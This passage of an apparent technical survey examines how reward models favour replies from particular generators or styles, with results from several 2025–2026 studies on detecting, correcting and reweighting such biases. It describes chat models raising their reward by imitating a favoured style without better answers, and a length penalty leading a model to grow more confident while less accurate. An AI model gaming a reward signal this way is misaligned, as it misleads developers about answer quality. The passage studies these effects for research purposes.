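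A defensible comparison of probe scores needs to include:

1. The score for every framing pair, with variation in both the test framing and the ordinary-use framing. Ten pairs are a reasonable minimum, but the study should calculate the reliability from its own data.
2. The AUROC of every layer before folding around 0.5, and how far the best layer moves when the researchers resample the items. Leaving out the first and last layers is not a proven repair. When Noël tested this on new framings, the estimated effect on reliability ranged from −0.28 to +0.24.
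3. The average score and standard deviation of control directions for each model, with the same prompts, layers and settings.
4. A surface baseline on the scoring prompts. If it comes close to 1, the study needs prompts in which tests and real requests share formats and sources.
5. The chat template, the tokens in the average, any shortening of prompts and the encoding of line breaks.
6. Results for every model tested, including families that break the trend, with an interval that reflects the number of models and families.

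A comparison based on direct questions needs to report the result for each question, the share of usable answers and the origin of the transcripts in both classes. It should also use transcripts of real use in which the replies come from the same model family as the judge, or show that the ranking stays the same with replies from other families.

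## Source signals in reward models

A reward model has the same last step as a linear probe, but its training also changes the network that produces the activation. If a reply's source helps predict which reply people prefer, training can strengthen the source signal in the activation as well as make the last step rely on it. Developers use the reward model's score to train chat models with reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several replies, and to filter training data.

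### From an activation to a preference

A reward model reads a prompt x and a reply y and takes the activation h at the last token of the final layer. The reward is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

The training data consists of pairs in which someone preferred one reply to another. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

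If two replies get rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, which gives a predicted probability of 82% that people will choose the first reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the reply they chose, so it is 0.20 if they chose the first and 1.70 if they chose the second. Training adjusts w and the network beneath it to lower the average loss.

Only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect. A generator's identity therefore can't help predict the choice between two replies from that generator, but it can help a lot when the replies come from different generators.

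Suppose models A and B each answer every prompt, and people prefer A's reply 80% of the time. A reward model that uses only the identity of the generator minimises its loss by scoring A's replies higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. It predicts 80% of the choices correctly without using the content of the replies, and its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the reward model also scores content but keeps this 1.39 advantage for A, it can still give the worse reply a higher reward. For example, when the content of B's reply scores 1.0 higher, A's reply still gets the higher reward, by 0.39.

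### Twenty-one generators

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such shortcuts in two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to chatbots. Each opening message received up to four replies from a pool of 21 models, and the user rated every reply from 1 to 100. The model with the top-rated reply then wrote the rest of the replies in that conversation. In COMMUNITY, Llama-3.3-70B wrote every reply and users picked the best of four. The researchers used 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from COMMUNITY.

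They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Every pair appears in 20 subsets and is missing from the other five. For each pair they computed

memorisation = average P with the pair in training − average P without it,

where P is the predicted probability of the user's actual choice. If P averages 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, memorisation is 0.5. All of a user's pairs stay together, so a reward model can't learn someone's taste from one pair and apply it to a held-out one.

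Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these values from features of each pair. They used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each group of features contributed. The table gives the average size of the contribution for the four most important groups in PRISM.

| Features | P with the pair in training | P without it | Memorisation |
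|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the replies | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The generators' identity comes first in every column. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs in which the user had rejected the reply from a generally preferred generator. The drop was smaller when the training data included such pairs. This fits the example of models A and B, in which training produces a general preference for some generators and the reward model then has to memorise the exceptions.

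Generator identity is the strongest factor on some measures but not on others. When Verhoeven and colleagues use each group of features alone to predict the results, the gap between ratings explains 36%, 30% and 21% of the variance in the three columns, while generator identity explains 27%, 12% and 2%. Part of identity's contribution may reflect the design of PRISM. Replies come from different models only in the first turn, so the identity features also indicate whether a pair comes from the first turn or a later one, where the replies are probably more alike and harder to rank. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causes. A smaller version of the experiment with a model three times the size led to the same conclusions.

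Using a single generator does not remove every source signal. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did unusually badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models had no information about users, so any such signal must have come from the prompts and choices. Education and recruitment wave coincide too closely for the data to show which one matters.

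### When favouring a generator is an error

The reward models' preferences largely matched the users'. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 generators by average human rating and by average reward. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, which means they put more than 90% of pairs of generators in the same order. Some agreement is expected because the reward models learned from these same users.

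Recognising a good generator can help a reward model. If a generator's replies are usually better, its style is evidence of quality when a reply is hard to judge directly. People may also like the style itself, for example because it is clearer. As in the substitution test from the restaurant reviews, one can rewrite a reply in another generator's style, keep its content, and ask people to rate it again. If the reward changes but the human ratings don't, the reward model is relying on the source.

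A reward model's preference for certain generators' style does harm when that style doesn't indicate better answers. In reinforcement learning, one chat model writes all the candidate replies, so knowing which generators are better on average doesn't help to choose among them. But the chat model can still increase its reward by writing more like a favoured generator, without giving better answers. For this use, accuracy on pairs from the same generator matters more than overall accuracy, and developers of reward models should report the two separately. Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend testing on generators absent from the training data, which is equivalent to leaving out a dataset.

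Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *CHARM* that reward models give disproportionately high scores to replies from certain models. They compared the scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies. A model with a 100-point Elo lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. If a reward model gives the leading model's replies an average win probability of 80%, it overrates that model.

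CHARM uses the Elo ratings to build less biased preference data and to adjust the reward model's scores. The adjusted reward models were more accurate on two reward model benchmarks, RM-Bench and the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, and chat models trained with them performed better. CHARM is the only remedy covered here that was designed and tested for generator identity. But an Elo rating is an average over many prompts, so it can show that a reward model overrates a generator but not which replies it overrates. If voters also favour a generator's style over better content, calibrating to their votes preserves that bias.

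### Measuring a style without knowing the author

A reward model may favour a style even when the model known for it did not write the reply. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical a reply is of a given language model m. They started with the log-probability per byte of text,

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

Fluent, ordinary text gets a high value from every model, so they subtracted the median value from nine other models:

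Δs_m = s_m − median of the other models' values.

A reply with a value of −0.60 under m and a median of −0.70 under the other models has a Δs_m of +0.10, so it is relatively typical of m. The researchers computed Δs_m for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 replies to 2,400 real user prompts. They correlated it with the rewards from five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

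The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model, or about 1% of the variance in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues put the strongest correlations for individual language models at 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variance. In their detailed results, the largest correlation for each reward model is between 0.23 and 0.37, or 5% to 14%. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, although none was built on that model.

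These figures don't separate style from quality. Replies that are relatively likely under Qwen2.5-7B may be better on average, which would also explain why five different reward models agree. The calculation also pools replies to different prompts, whereas Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. If prompts in Chinese get higher rewards and Qwen models are relatively good at predicting Chinese text, a correlation would appear even if style never affected a choice between two replies. Correlating the differences within each pair would remove this problem, and using pairs with equal human ratings would reduce the effect of quality.

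### Replies from the reward model's own base

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. Chat models process their own text differently from other text, so a reward model might also score its base model's text differently. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 977 prompts and replies from eight models. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted each one's scores into a ranking of the eight replies, then compared reward models built on Tulu 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

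The eight generators differ in quality, but every reward model judged the same replies, so differences in their rankings can't come from the replies alone. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's replies higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true of Llama and Qwen. Malik and colleagues call the effect slight but statistically significant.

Reward models tended to favour replies from their base model even when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same preference data, either Tulu's or a collection from the company Skywork. The comparison tested whether reward models built on Tulu favoured its replies because they had also learned from preference data that favours Tulu. The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tulu's data, which includes replies from Tulu, ranked Tulu's replies higher than reward models trained on Skywork's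 data did.

This comparison controls for the preference data but not for what each base model learned earlier. It doesn't show that style is the cause either, because a reward model might also fail to penalize the kinds of mistakes its base model makes. The effect isn't apparent in the figures from Fein and colleagues. For text typical of Qwen3-8B, the correlation with reward was 0.06 for the reward model built on Qwen3-8B, and 0.06 and 0.08 for the two built on Llama.

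A mismatch between base models can hurt performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and to pick the best of 16 replies from Tulu before this training. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. Before PPO training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
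|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama were the best on the benchmark and at choosing among Tulu's replies, but PPO with them improved the chat model by at most 2.3 points. They evidently rank Tulu's replies well at the start of training, so the problem probably arises as training changes how the chat model writes. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could be part of the reason, but neither study tests this.

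### Correcting the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from finished reward models. They built a difference-of-means direction p for each bias, scaled it to length 1, and projected it out of the final activation, as one can do with a source direction in a probe. Because the reward is a linear function of that activation, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

The correction therefore subtracts from the reward a multiple of the reply's score along the bias direction. It needs no retraining, and if the reward model gives that direction no weight, it leaves the reward unchanged.

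To study length bias, the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. One reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise but 56% when it was wordy. After the correction, these figures rose to 82% and 76%. The method also reduced penalties for expressing uncertainty and, in some reward models, preferences for answers in certain list positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points.

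The correction failed for sycophancy. On multiple-choice maths problems that the same reward model could solve, it preferred a user's wrong suggestion 76% of the time before the correction and 89% after. On problems it couldn't solve, it accepted a user's correct suggestion 96% of the time before the correction and 28% after. Because agreeing with the user is sometimes right, removing the direction for agreement also removed useful information.

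Fein and colleagues group model style with sycophancy among the biases that resist a linear correction, but they report no corrected rewards for style. A linear classifier detected the style difference in the final activations with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85. After they removed a single direction, the AUROC fell to about 0.54 in four reward models and 0.62 in the fifth. The results for length were similar. This evidence is indirect and mixed, but it suggests that a correction for style may work better than their grouping implies. To build one, a researcher would need replies from different generators with similar human ratings, so that the direction does not also capture quality. Removing one direction may not be enough, because the average activations for 21 generators can differ along as many as 20 directions.

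Other recent corrections target format and tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) was evaluated on biases such as length, authority, sycophancy and sentiment, and on 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and human preference conflict. Generators differ in many of these features, so these methods may indirectly weaken a source signal, but the tests don't measure this effect.

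### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change the training instead of the finished score. For each training pair, they use fixed rules to edit the preferred reply, neutralising its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while trying to keep the content. They then check how much the edit changes the reward model's preference:

1. Compute the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected reply.
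2. Compute it again with the edited version of the preferred reply.
3. Set the sensitivity s to the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the rejected reply now gets the higher reward.
4. Multiply the pair's loss by max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the gap falls from 1.2 to 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. The calculation continues throughout training, because a reward model's reliance on a shortcut can change.

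On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style conflicts with quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. When the researchers instead calculated the weights before training and kept them fixed, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the result of ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues' method could be used to test for source signals, though they did not use it that way. The edit would be a paraphrase by another generator, and a large change in reward would suggest that the reward model relies on the original author's style. The paraphrase would have to preserve quality, which fixed rules can't ensure. As with probes, reweighting can't supply missing examples. If one generator's replies are preferred in nearly every comparison in the data, the builder needs new pairs in which both replies come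 from the same generator.

### Moving the pressure to another bias

Even a correction that works on a benchmark can fail once a chat model trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one bias can lead the chat model to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in a reply. As they increased the penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused the changes in confidence and accuracy, since both stayed at their original levels in the same training without it.

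The results don't fully establish the proposed mechanism. Shorter replies give the model less room to recall facts or work through an answer, which could lower accuracy even if the model did not shift to another bias. The rise in confidence is also small, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Still, anyone measuring only reply length would have judged this correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark with a fixed set of replies can rule out such failures. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark results but start training from different chat models. Depending on the chat model, the correction works without side effects, helps but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because training leads the chat model to produce replies outside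 the benchmark. They also review 30 published remedies and find that the reported evidence for each is too weak to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

Their experiments cover length, confidence and sycophancy, but the objection could apply strongly to source signals. A generator's style consists of many related habits, such as its typical length, layout and level of confidence. Removing one of these habits from the reward still lets a chat model use the others during training.

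Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two chat models of different origins, either by briefly training the chat models with it or by using it to choose the best of many replies. The test should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If the correction is meant to remove source signals, the test can also include the style measure from Fein and colleagues. If a chat model's replies become more typical of a generator the reward model favoured, while their correctness and human ratings stay the same, the reward model is probably still rewarding that generator's style.
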